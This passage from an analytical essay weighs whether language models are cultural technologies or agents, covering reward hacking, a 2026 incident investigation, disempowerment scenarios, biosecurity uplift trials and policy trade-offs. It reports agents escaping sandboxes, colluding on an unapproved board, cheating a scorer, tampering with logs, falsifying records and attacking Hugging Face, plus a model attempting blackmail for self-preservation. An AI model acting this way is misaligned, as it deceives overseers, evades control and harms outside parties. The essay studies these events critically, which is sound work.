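Few of these writers would accept every step without qualification, and in the *Science* article Farrell and colleagues allow that future systems might be agents. The article also explains why people resist the conclusion that today's models are not agents. People find large social systems hard to think about, it argues, and so turn them into characters, as they do with markets and states. It calls chatbots "the successor to Hercules, Anansi, and Peter Rabbit". This habit may explain why some users become attached to a chatbot, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot is an agent, because people who are quick to see agents will see them whether or not any are there.

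The argument depends on the word "only". A model's origins in human text leave open whether it does anything besides pass that text on.

### Libraries, librarians and invented names

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) is the most careful examination of whether language models only pass on existing content. The paper calls Gopnik's view "bibliotechnism" and spends half its length defending it.

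Lederman and Mahowald use a photocopier to illustrate what they call derivative meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet. The word on a photocopy of the page refers to him too, even if the page blew into a faulty copier by accident. The copier has no knowledge of Shakespeare, but its marks trace back to a biographer who does. If language models are cultural technologies and nothing more, all the meaning in their output must be derivative.

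Language models write sentences nobody has written before, but this does not prove that they do more than transmit content. Lederman and Mahowald illustrate this with an imaginary program that replaces every name in a sentence with another name at random. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because its words and structure both come from people. A program that drew single words at random might produce the same sentence by luck, but Lederman and Mahowald judge that it would then mean no more than letters blown into sand by the wind. The important difference is that the first program's output reliably depends on the right features of its input. Likewise, a model that learned from intelligible text writes intelligible text, and one that learned from gibberish would presumably write gibberish.

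Invented names are harder to explain as copying. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up a name for them and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, became paranoid and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. This is plainly Robespierre, but probably nobody had ever called him Marion Starlight, so the model can't have copied the link between the name and the man. They also proposed asking a model to draw a new picture out of keyboard characters and name its parts, so that neither the names nor the things they refer to would have existed before. They expected models to manage this but did not test how reliably models can do it.

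Someone who wants to keep all the meaning derivative has to find a person whose intentions give the new name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

| Whose intentions might supply the meaning | Their objection |
| --- | --- |
| The people who rated answers in post-training | A model without post-training could probably do the task too |
| The developers, as a thermometer's maker intends every reading to be a temperature | The same model would produce meaningful text if one team built it as a chatbot, and meaningless text if another built it to measure probabilities |
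| The user who wrote the prompt | A random generator could produce the same prompt by chance, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre |
| The reader | A reader understands words in the sand equally well, yet the wind meant nothing by them |

They find the reader the most promising candidate, and that seems to work well for Robespierre because the description around the name tells readers who he is. But a simpler explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. That explanation also predicts how the model will answer further questions about her.

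According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if they explain its behaviour well. Wanting coffee explains why someone buys it far more simply than the biology of her cells does. By contrast, saying that an apple wants to reach the ground predicts its behaviour less well than gravity does.

Many philosophers reject interpretationism, and Lederman and Mahowald claim only that anyone who gives it some credence should become more confident that models have intentions. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose someone thinks interpretationism has a 30% chance of being true. If it is true, she thinks the chance that models have intentions is 20% before considering the invented names and 80% after. If it is false, she thinks the chance is 10% either way. Her overall estimate rises from 13% to 31%, a substantial change, but she still thinks that models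 probably have no intentions.

This result counts against Shalizi's claim that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, unless he can show that interpretationism is wrong. It gives little reason for alarm by itself because, as Lederman and Mahowald point out, rabbits and spiders have beliefs and desires too.

### What tools and rewards add

The software industry uses "AI agent" for a language model connected to an ordinary program. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, stresses how mundane this arrangement is. The program prompts the model, carries out the command the model writes, adds the result to the next prompt and repeats. Calling a product an agent doesn't make it one in the philosophical sense, but the loop does give the model feedback on its last command, in the form of error messages, files and replies from other computers.

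Commands also have effects that library books don't. A machine that follows a lock-picking manual opens doors, whereas the manual only passes on the skill. Underwood describes cultural technologies as "transmitting and enacting patterns of behavior", which fits systems that issue commands better than transmission alone. But if a cultural technology can enact behaviour, the fact that a system is a cultural technology is no evidence that it won't act.

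Training with rewards weakens the argument further, because it changes how often a model does something regardless of how often people wrote about it. Suppose a model attempts test problems honestly 99% of the time and succeeds in a tenth of those attempts. The other 1% of the time it cheats, which always works, and the scoring program can't distinguish cheating from honest solutions. The developer then trains the model to imitate its own successful attempts.

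| Rounds of training | Share of attempts that cheat |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 91% |

These numbers are invented and real training methods are more complicated, but the mechanism is the same. The model may have learned from human text that cheating is possible. The scoring program made cheating the model's usual behaviour, although nobody wanted that.

### The incidents of 2026

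The best account of the Hugging Face attack comes from outside investigators. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from another research group, Redwood Research, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had been testing two models on 898 computer-security puzzles called ExploitGym. According to Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, about 95% of the agents involved ran on one of the models, which was internal and unreleased. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it from affecting other computers. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of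 them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

In a blog post summarizing the findings, Ryan Greenblatt, the contractor from Redwood, says that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on every puzzle. They then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. The newsletter Platformer reports that some agents offered to end their own runs early to benefit the others, and that agents falsified records of the commands they had run.

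Early reports said the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers. According to the journalist Mathew Ingram, METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the scoring program worked. Either way, the attack served a purpose related to the test.

The investigation has limits. To see everything, each of the three investigators would have had to read about 3,900 messages and files a day for all six days. They worked on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI redacted parts of the report, though METR says that the redactions it doesn't point out removed nothing important to its conclusions. The agents' written reasoning may also be a poor guide to what caused their behaviour, so the records of their actions are firmer evidence than the reasons they wrote down.

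Other developers' models have taken similar actions. In July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured security tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, all of them in 10 runs. If the actions had been spread at random, about 18 runs would have contained at least one. Either models that took one unsanctioned action tended to take another in the same run, or some tasks gave them more opportunities than others.

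### Applying the *Science* article's own test

According to the *Science* article, agents act on a changing world, build models of it, revise those models and design new goals. Language models that use tools and are trained with rewards now do some of these things, though none in quite the way an animal does.

Language models clearly act on a changing world, if computers and the people who use them count as part of it. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026), researchers gave six AI agents email accounts, persistent file storage and full access to a computer's command line, then put them on a live chat server for two weeks. Twenty colleagues made requests, some harmless and some designed to expose weaknesses. The researchers identified ten vulnerabilities and six cases of safe behaviour. Nobody could have scripted the replies, because what the agents said depended on what twenty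 people chose to say to them.

There is also good evidence that models can work out how an unfamiliar system behaves. GPT-5 did this with the blicket machines by choosing its own tests, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack apparently tried to do the same with a scoring program. The machines and the program are both artificial and much simpler than the world a child explores, so Gopnik may reasonably want more than this when she asks for exploration of the external world.

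AI agents resemble animals least in how they revise a model of the world. An agent can abandon an idea when a test fails, but its parameters normally stay the same while it works, so what it learns is lost at the end of a run unless something stores it. Stored notes can partly make up for this, as in the "stateful" agents with long-term memory that Underwood discussed in February 2026. The message board had a similar effect in July, because one agent could use what another had found. A child who learns that a stove is hot doesn't have to reread a note about it, but the two kinds of memory might have much the same result for other people.

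The agents in July designed a novel goal if new intermediate goals count. Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, but the attack was a step towards something the test already rewarded, and there is no sign that they came to value anything unrelated to it. If a novel goal can't be a step towards an existing one, many animals, such as spiders, would probably fail to qualify too.

Current systems therefore meet the first condition on the list, the next two in a limited way, and the last only on a generous reading. They fall short of being agents in the article's full sense, but they are very different from the library catalogue the article compares them to.

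### How defenders of the framing reply

A common reply is that the July attack was a failure of organizations. The writer Venkatesh Rao describes two camps, one that sees an early machine civilization and one that sees an ordinary security failure, with exposed passwords, badly isolated software and an irresponsible test. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) also reject the language of rebellion but maintain that the systems pose risks. They have a point, since talk of rogue machines can suggest that no company was responsible. Better isolation might well have prevented the attack.

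OpenAI's mistakes explain why the attack was possible, but they don't fully explain why it happened. The agents kept looking for ways to get what the test rewarded, and when one way failed they tried others. Water leaking from a cracked pipe only goes where gravity takes it, so an engineer who expected only leaks would design the wrong safeguards.

People also supplied the goal, since OpenAI had told the agents to solve hacking puzzles. The *Science* article similarly points out that models that reason step by step regularly start from a conversation with a user. But supplying a goal doesn't authorize every means of reaching it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) calls the incident an early example of an AI system that has "gone rogue", because no human knew of the attack or approved it. It also notes that the models' parameters never left OpenAI's computers. Such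 an attack fits the ordinary meaning of rogue agency, which is harmful action in pursuit of an aim that the people responsible did not authorize.

Farrell is right that markets and bureaucracies also do harm without intentions, but this reply supports the other side. If a system can do serious harm without intentions, then even if language models have none, that is no reason to expect them to be safe.

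After the attack, Farrell and Shalizi replied with an essay that deals with it directly, *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, published in the *Economist* in October 2026. They compare models to the singers of epic poems whom two scholars recorded in Yugoslavia in the 1930s. The singers couldn't read and didn't memorize thousands of lines. They recombined stock characters, phrases and scenes as they sang, so every performance was different. Shalizi had sketched the idea in a talk that March. *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi 2026) argues that generative AI works by formula, as does much of human culture, and that formulas come from tradition, so it calls the technology "mechanized/prosthetic tradition".

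On this account, an AI agent is a storybook that can act out its stories. It generates the next step a helpful assistant would take, issues the command and adds the result to the story. Like Shanahan's role-playing chatbot, it can also slip from one role into another. When a version of Claude tried to blackmail people, Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent had apparently stopped after realizing what it was part of, but it rejoined when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

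The tone of the agents' messages fits this account. Ingram quotes one that reads "Wow huge distributed agent swarm", which could come from a thriller. But stories don't obviously explain why so many agents spent days on a scoring program, since fictional villains rarely have that goal. Rewards in training would explain it better. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

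An experiment could help separate the two explanations. Researchers would train two otherwise identical models, one on text without stories about rebellious machines, and give both the same test with a loophole. If the model trained without the stories broke the rules just as often, rewards would be the more likely cause. In that case, changing the training text would do little good, and developers would have to fix the scoring instead.

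Gopnik doesn't address the incident in her recent statements. She published her July essay six weeks before METR's report and gave her Los Angeles talk even earlier.

Farrell and Shalizi still think that models are cultural technologies and that people who expect machine gods are mistaken. But they now describe systems that act on the world, respond to the results and "go bad". They also think it is even harder to make such agents behave well when developers ask them to play hackers. The storybook essay drops the idea that a cultural technology only transmits, and the argument that models are safe because of their origins depended on that idea.

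### How much agency a danger requires

Goal-directed behaviour is dangerous because it is persistent. If people block one route to a result, the system tries another, and either the result or the route harms somebody. A system can behave this way even if somebody else set its goal, it has no lasting memory, and it is only playing a part. An attack on a company's computers does the same damage whether or not the attacker has beliefs. This kind of risk therefore doesn't require agency in the demanding sense of the *Science* article. The claim that only agents pose the dangers of agents is true only in a much weaker sense of "agent", which some systems of 2026 satisfy.

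This doesn't mean that such systems are likely to wipe out humanity. The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan, who thinks AI may already have reached something like general intelligence, considers that about as likely as an alien landing (Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*). Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, is far more worried. In her personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last. The July attack can't settle their disagreement, because agents that cheat on a test are a long way from agents that could defeat every human effort to stop them. But Kaplan's comparison is a poor one because, unlike an alien landing, an attack by AI agents has already happened and been investigated.

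The demanding list still helps in judging how far such harm could go. An agent whose only aim is a high score may have no reason to continue once the test is over, and its developer can remove the incentive by fixing the scoring program. If its memory lasts only for a single run, it can't prepare for months. A system that kept learning and set its own long-term goals would lack both limits, so the risk will probably grow if developers add lasting memory or let agents choose their own projects.

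## Catastrophes without rogue agents, and whether the two sets of concerns compete

AI agents that escape their developers' control might one day cause a catastrophe, but governments have already caused enormous ones by acting on bad information. Around 1960, Chinese provincial officials reported much larger harvests than farmers had brought in. The central authorities took grain based on those reports, and more than 30 million people starved to death. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi treat this famine as a precedent for what language models could do inside a government.

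### How a bad summary can lead to famine

Suppose a district harvests 100 tonnes of grain, needs 65 to feed itself, and must hand over 30% of whatever it reports (the numbers are invented). If its officials report the harvest honestly, the district keeps 70 tonnes. If they report 200 tonnes to impress their superiors, the state takes 60 and leaves 40, which is 25 less than the district needs. People can starve without anyone intending it, while a leader who looks only at the reports believes the harvest was a record.

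The false figures did so much damage partly because people who contradicted them risked punishment. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no substantial famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press, because people there can publicly contradict the official account.

Farrell and Shalizi describe how a language model could give a government similar blind spots. Leaders could use a model to explain official doctrine to every subordinate and apply it to cases the doctrine's writers never considered. A senior Pentagon official already wants employees to use AI agents to check proposed actions against the national defence strategy. If developers train such a model to avoid awkward subjects, its guidance can read smoothly but omit them, and officials who rely on it will find it harder to see what has gone wrong.

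Farrell and Shalizi don't predict this outcome. Their "hesitant bet" is that leaders will find bureaucracies with language models harder to control than either critics or enthusiasts expect. But nothing in their account limits how bad the harm could be, so the cultural-technology framing allows for catastrophe if a powerful institution trusts a bad summary and nobody can correct it.

### When institutions stop needing people

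*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower catastrophe. People influence large institutions openly, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions need them. A company needs workers, an army needs soldiers who will obey, and a government needs taxpayers, so each must keep enough people reasonably content.

If AI does people's work better and more cheaply, companies that keep their workers will lose business to those that replace them, so each company has a reason to replace its workers even if its managers dislike the overall result. As institutions need people less, people lose influence over them, and losses in one area make others worse. For example, companies that no longer depend on workers can spend their profits on lobbying for laws that suit them. Eventually, people may have too little influence to reverse the process.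 Kulveit and colleagues consider this an existential risk, although it doesn't require any AI system to seize power.

They compare the result to states that depend on oil revenue and have less reason to listen to their citizens. To use invented numbers, suppose a government gets 70% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A strike that stops half of all paid work costs it 35% of its revenue. If AI companies' profits replace most wages and the share from wage taxes falls to 10%, the same strike costs it 5%. Citizens can still vote, but they have much less power to make the government respect the vote.

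The part of the argument about culture resembles the concerns of people who call models cultural technologies. Until recently, a story or belief could spread only if people repeated it. Sperber and Mercier's followers think this need for repetition shapes ideas to suit human minds. If models write much of what circulates, and other models select and summarize it, ideas that are bad for people could spread more easily.

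There is little evidence so far of the whole process. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines its possible beginnings in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Severe signs that a user might be losing touch with reality or with their own values appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The paper also argues that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If the people in those teams defer to the assistant's values, and the teams win because they are more efficient, economically important work could drift away from what people want. This is a plausible first step, but the conversations don't show that it has happened.

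Dependence on an AI system can weaken control over it even when nobody loses a legal right. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organization can keep its authority over a system, and physical access to the off switch, but have no workable alternative if it shuts the system down. A hospital would be in this position if it had dismissed everyone who could run its schedule by hand. It could test whether it can manage without the system by switching it off for a day. The proposed protections are independent fallback systems, staff who keep the relevant skills, and rehearsed procedures for changing over.

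The sociological objection to these scenarios is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, notes that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes disempowerment worse but none that slows it. He makes the same complaint about the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who expects many smaller harms to accumulate until society collapses. Neither scenario includes serious opposition, but Jedlička expects people to organize against AI, or in favour of it, long before disaster. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause great upheaval, much as a rumour that a bank will fail can make its customers withdraw their money and cause the failure.

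New technologies have often provoked organized resistance, which supports his view. But Chicago's grain farmers could organize because elevator operators still needed their grain. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario is most dangerous if people notice what they are losing only after institutions no longer need them. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing, and measures of dependence, such as the hospital's test, would help settle it.

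### What happens when a library answers any question

Dangerous knowledge is a more immediate problem. Libraries have always held books that could help someone make a weapon, but a reader has to find the right ones, understand them and fill in what they leave out. A language model can do much of this for the reader. The danger comes from the person asking, so it doesn't depend on whether the model is an agent. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own.

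The largest public trial of whether models help beginners in a biology laboratory took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 people with little laboratory experience work for eight weeks on tasks based on how scientists build a virus. They randomly gave 77 of the participants access to the internet and leading language models, with some of the models' safeguards switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. In the group with models, 4 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) in the other group.

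This result offers limited reassurance because very few people in either group finished. The results are compatible with a completion rate with models anywhere from about a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would miss a true doubling of the rate more than half the time. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, also notes the trial's low statistical power.

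Less demanding measures suggest that the models helped somewhat. The group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

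Someone who thinks of models as libraries might explain the trial's result by saying that reading can't replace practice at a laboratory bench, which fits with both groups rating YouTube as their most helpful resource. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* summarizes a later analysis of the participants' conversations by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and RAND, a research institute, which found that the models had often given incorrect advice. Hands-on skill may stay hard to learn from text, but developers can correct bad advice, so the trial is a poor guide to what newer models can do.

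Models help far more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) reports that beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the people using them. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, calls the evidence on laboratory work mixed and suggests that people with some university training may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers.

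### What developers have said since the trial

In June 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a change to that threshold, so anyone comparing the company's assessments has to check which version of the threshold each one used.

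By October, Anthropic was telling potential investors that its best models had shown abilities that "could provide meaningful assistance" to people seeking such weapons. *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes this from the company's stock market filing. Companies have legal reasons to mention every serious risk in such a filing, so the statement doesn't measure how much help the models give.

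In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its own risk framework. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level, and the company limited access to its full hacking abilities.

Developers have also begun testing whether models can produce new biological knowledge. OpenAI's tests for GPT-6.2 include predicting the results of 21 unpublished experiments and inventing computational methods (Turner 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). These tests measure abilities that a library doesn't have. If models can make discoveries in biology, as they have in mathematics, removing dangerous documents from their training text won't be enough to keep them from supplying dangerous knowledge.

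Developers can restrict what their models answer, as a library can lock away some of its books. SecureBio helps track how well this works with 542 questions, sorted into topics it would restrict, topics for verified researchers, and biology that everyone should be able to learn about. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can treat the same question differently on different days. In early November, one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless questions rose from about 37% to 57%. Even then, a private company was deciding which questions to refuse, and many students with legitimate ones would not have gotten an answer.

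### Whether talk of superintelligence is a distraction

Farrell and colleagues claimed that the story of superintelligent agents distracts people from the real problems, but they offered no data. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain different news headlines. Some warned of catastrophe, and others described AI's immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophic risks but not less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they saw, people worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks.

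This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, but weaker evidence about institutions, which have fixed budgets and timetables. A respondent can be very concerned about both biased hiring software and human extinction, but a parliamentary committee with ten hearings a year has to divide them between the two. The narrower scope of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* may be an example of such a choice. A better test for institutions would compare how hearings, research grants and regulators' staffing changed in countries that gave catastrophic risks different amounts of attention.

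Farrell and Shalizi describe a different kind of harm. One of them asked a person close to DOGE, the Trump administration's programme of cuts to the federal government, whether firing many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because AI would match human abilities in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of the jobs anyway. This is only one anecdote, and Farrell and Shalizi accept that the cuts had many causes, but it suggests that confidence in superhuman AI can make existing institutions seem disposable. It would be unfair to blame people who fear superintelligence for this, since they usually want governments to have more expertise.

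People who worry about existential risk also study the institutions that Farrell and Gopnik care about. Kulveit and colleagues wrote about markets, states and culture to explain how humanity might lose control. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that has long treated AI as an existential risk, accepts in *Gradual disempowerment* that disempowerment could happen even if developers prevent AI from seeking power. These writers treat the two sets of concerns as complementary. Better institutions would help with both, as would knowing when people have come to depend too much on AI.

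### The dispute about speed

How much the concerns compete also depends on how fast AI will change society. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell describes two rival accounts. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, companies use AI to speed up AI research, and within a few years the systems surpass people and escape control. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this account in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect organizations to take decades to reorganize around AI, and note that air traffic control still uses some mid-twentieth-century technology.

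Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm from many sources, including some that nobody has predicted. They would put many defences outside the model. For instance, a model asked to write a persuasive email can't determine whether it will be used for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can detect thousands of suspicious messages.

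The same reasoning applies to biology. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) recommends several layers of protection, and the American government has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Such rules can stop a dangerous order whether the buyer learned what to ask for from a model, a book or a colleague. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Companies whose models could create the danger may therefore provide up to two-thirds of the money, which makes the lab's independence important.

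In a reply for the AI 2027 team, Alexander argued that AI is spreading much faster than earlier technologies. Doctors and other professionals can use a chatbot without waiting for their employer to redesign anything. If he is right, resilience could fail, because it depends on repairing the damage from one shock before the next arrives. Slow adoption by hospitals and airports would also offer little protection if the most important changes happened inside AI companies.

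In a joint article for the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025, members of both teams nevertheless endorsed transparency, auditing and the reporting of problems. They also agreed that an AI able to do everything people can would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon. They still disagree largely about whether and when that will happen.

### Evans and the societies of agents

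James Evans, who co-wrote the *Science* article, now expects a future with many AI agents. In a 2026 article, he and his colleagues imagine billions of people interacting with hundreds of billions of these agents, some of which will copy themselves, divide up a problem and combine the results. They still reject the picture of a single godlike machine and warn that it leads to policies against "a technology that may never exist". But they can now call AI both a social technology and an agent, because the agents they imagine do much of their work in groups.

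Evans and colleagues think correcting one model at a time, as developers do with human ratings, won't work for so many agents. They propose "institutional alignment", which gives agents defined roles and rules, like those of judges, lawyers and juries in a courtroom, and keeps people in some of the roles. For example, one government department's AI could audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI could check whether the executive branch's AI was respecting the constitution.

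The July attack on Hugging Face is a good argument for giving groups of agents rules, since its agents formed a group nobody had planned. But a courtroom works partly because a judge can disagree with a prosecutor. If the same underlying model played both roles, the judge might repeat the prosecutor's mistakes, just as the thousand voters repeated the mistakes of the one model they copied. Evans's checks and balances would therefore need models from different developers, or at least evidence that the models' errors were independent.

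The proposal also faces the problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If AI systems audit other AI systems and settle most disputes, people could remain formally in charge of institutions they no longer understand. Evans and colleagues insist on human participation but don't say how much would be enough.

### Policies that agree and policies that conflict

Many policies help with both sets of concerns, but others help with one at the expense of the other.

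| Policy | Effect on lost variety, shared knowledge and concentrated control | Effect on misuse and rogue agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audits by outsiders | Can reveal slanted answers and mistakes that models share | Can reveal dangerous abilities and attempts to evade control |
| Reporting incidents | Helps if the rules cover gradual harm | Warns regulators and other developers |
| Tested fallback systems | Preserve people's skills and bargaining power | Make it practical to switch off a dangerous system |
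| Limiting advanced models to a few licensed companies | Concentrates control | Leaves fewer companies to supervise |
| Answering some questions only for verified users | Gives companies more power over who can learn what | Makes dangerous help harder to get |
| Publishing the weights of the most capable models | Spreads control | Makes it impossible to withdraw a dangerous model |

Audits are the easiest to agree on because the same access serves both sets of concerns. An auditor who can run a model thousands of times and inspect its training data can check both whether it slants political answers and whether it tries to break out of a test environment. But the auditor's time is limited, so someone still has to decide what to check first.

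Incident reporting depends on what counts as an incident. California's law on advanced AI requires large developers to report events such as injuries caused by the loss of control of a model. The European Union's AI Act will also count breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, at least for systems it classes as high-risk. Neither definition would cover a forum that slowly loses its contributors or a language whose rarer words disappear. To address both sets of concerns, regulators would need regular measurements of gradual changes as well as reports of sudden events.

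The two sets of concerns conflict most over open weights. Releasing a model's weights limits its owner's power over it, which also means the developer can't monitor the copies or take them back. In September Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Outsiders have only the company's account of the case, but no company could have blocked those scientists if they had been running an open-weight model on their own computers.

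Developers often judge a release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already obtain. Before launching its model Beam, the company Reflection tested whether it helped beginners plan a biological attack more than Kimi K3 did, an open-weight model that was already available. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the trial was small and involved no laboratory work, and that its results were not statistically significant. The comparison is reasonable, since people could still use Kimi K3 if Reflection withheld Beam.

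If every developer compares its model only with the latest rival, though, small increases can add up. Suppose a rule allows a new model to give at most 10% more dangerous help than the best open model, and each release gives 5% more than the last. Every release passes, but after 15 releases the amount of dangerous help has doubled. Regulators could prevent this by also comparing each model with a fixed starting point, such as what a person could do with the internet alone.

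The conflict is also much smaller for models that are well behind the leaders. Apertus adds little danger when stronger open models are already available, so a country can release its own public model without waiting for agreement about the most capable ones. For the most capable models, a developer could first give outside researchers supervised access, then publish the weights several months later if they found no serious danger. This would delay the benefits of wider control, but the developer can't withdraw the weights once they are published.
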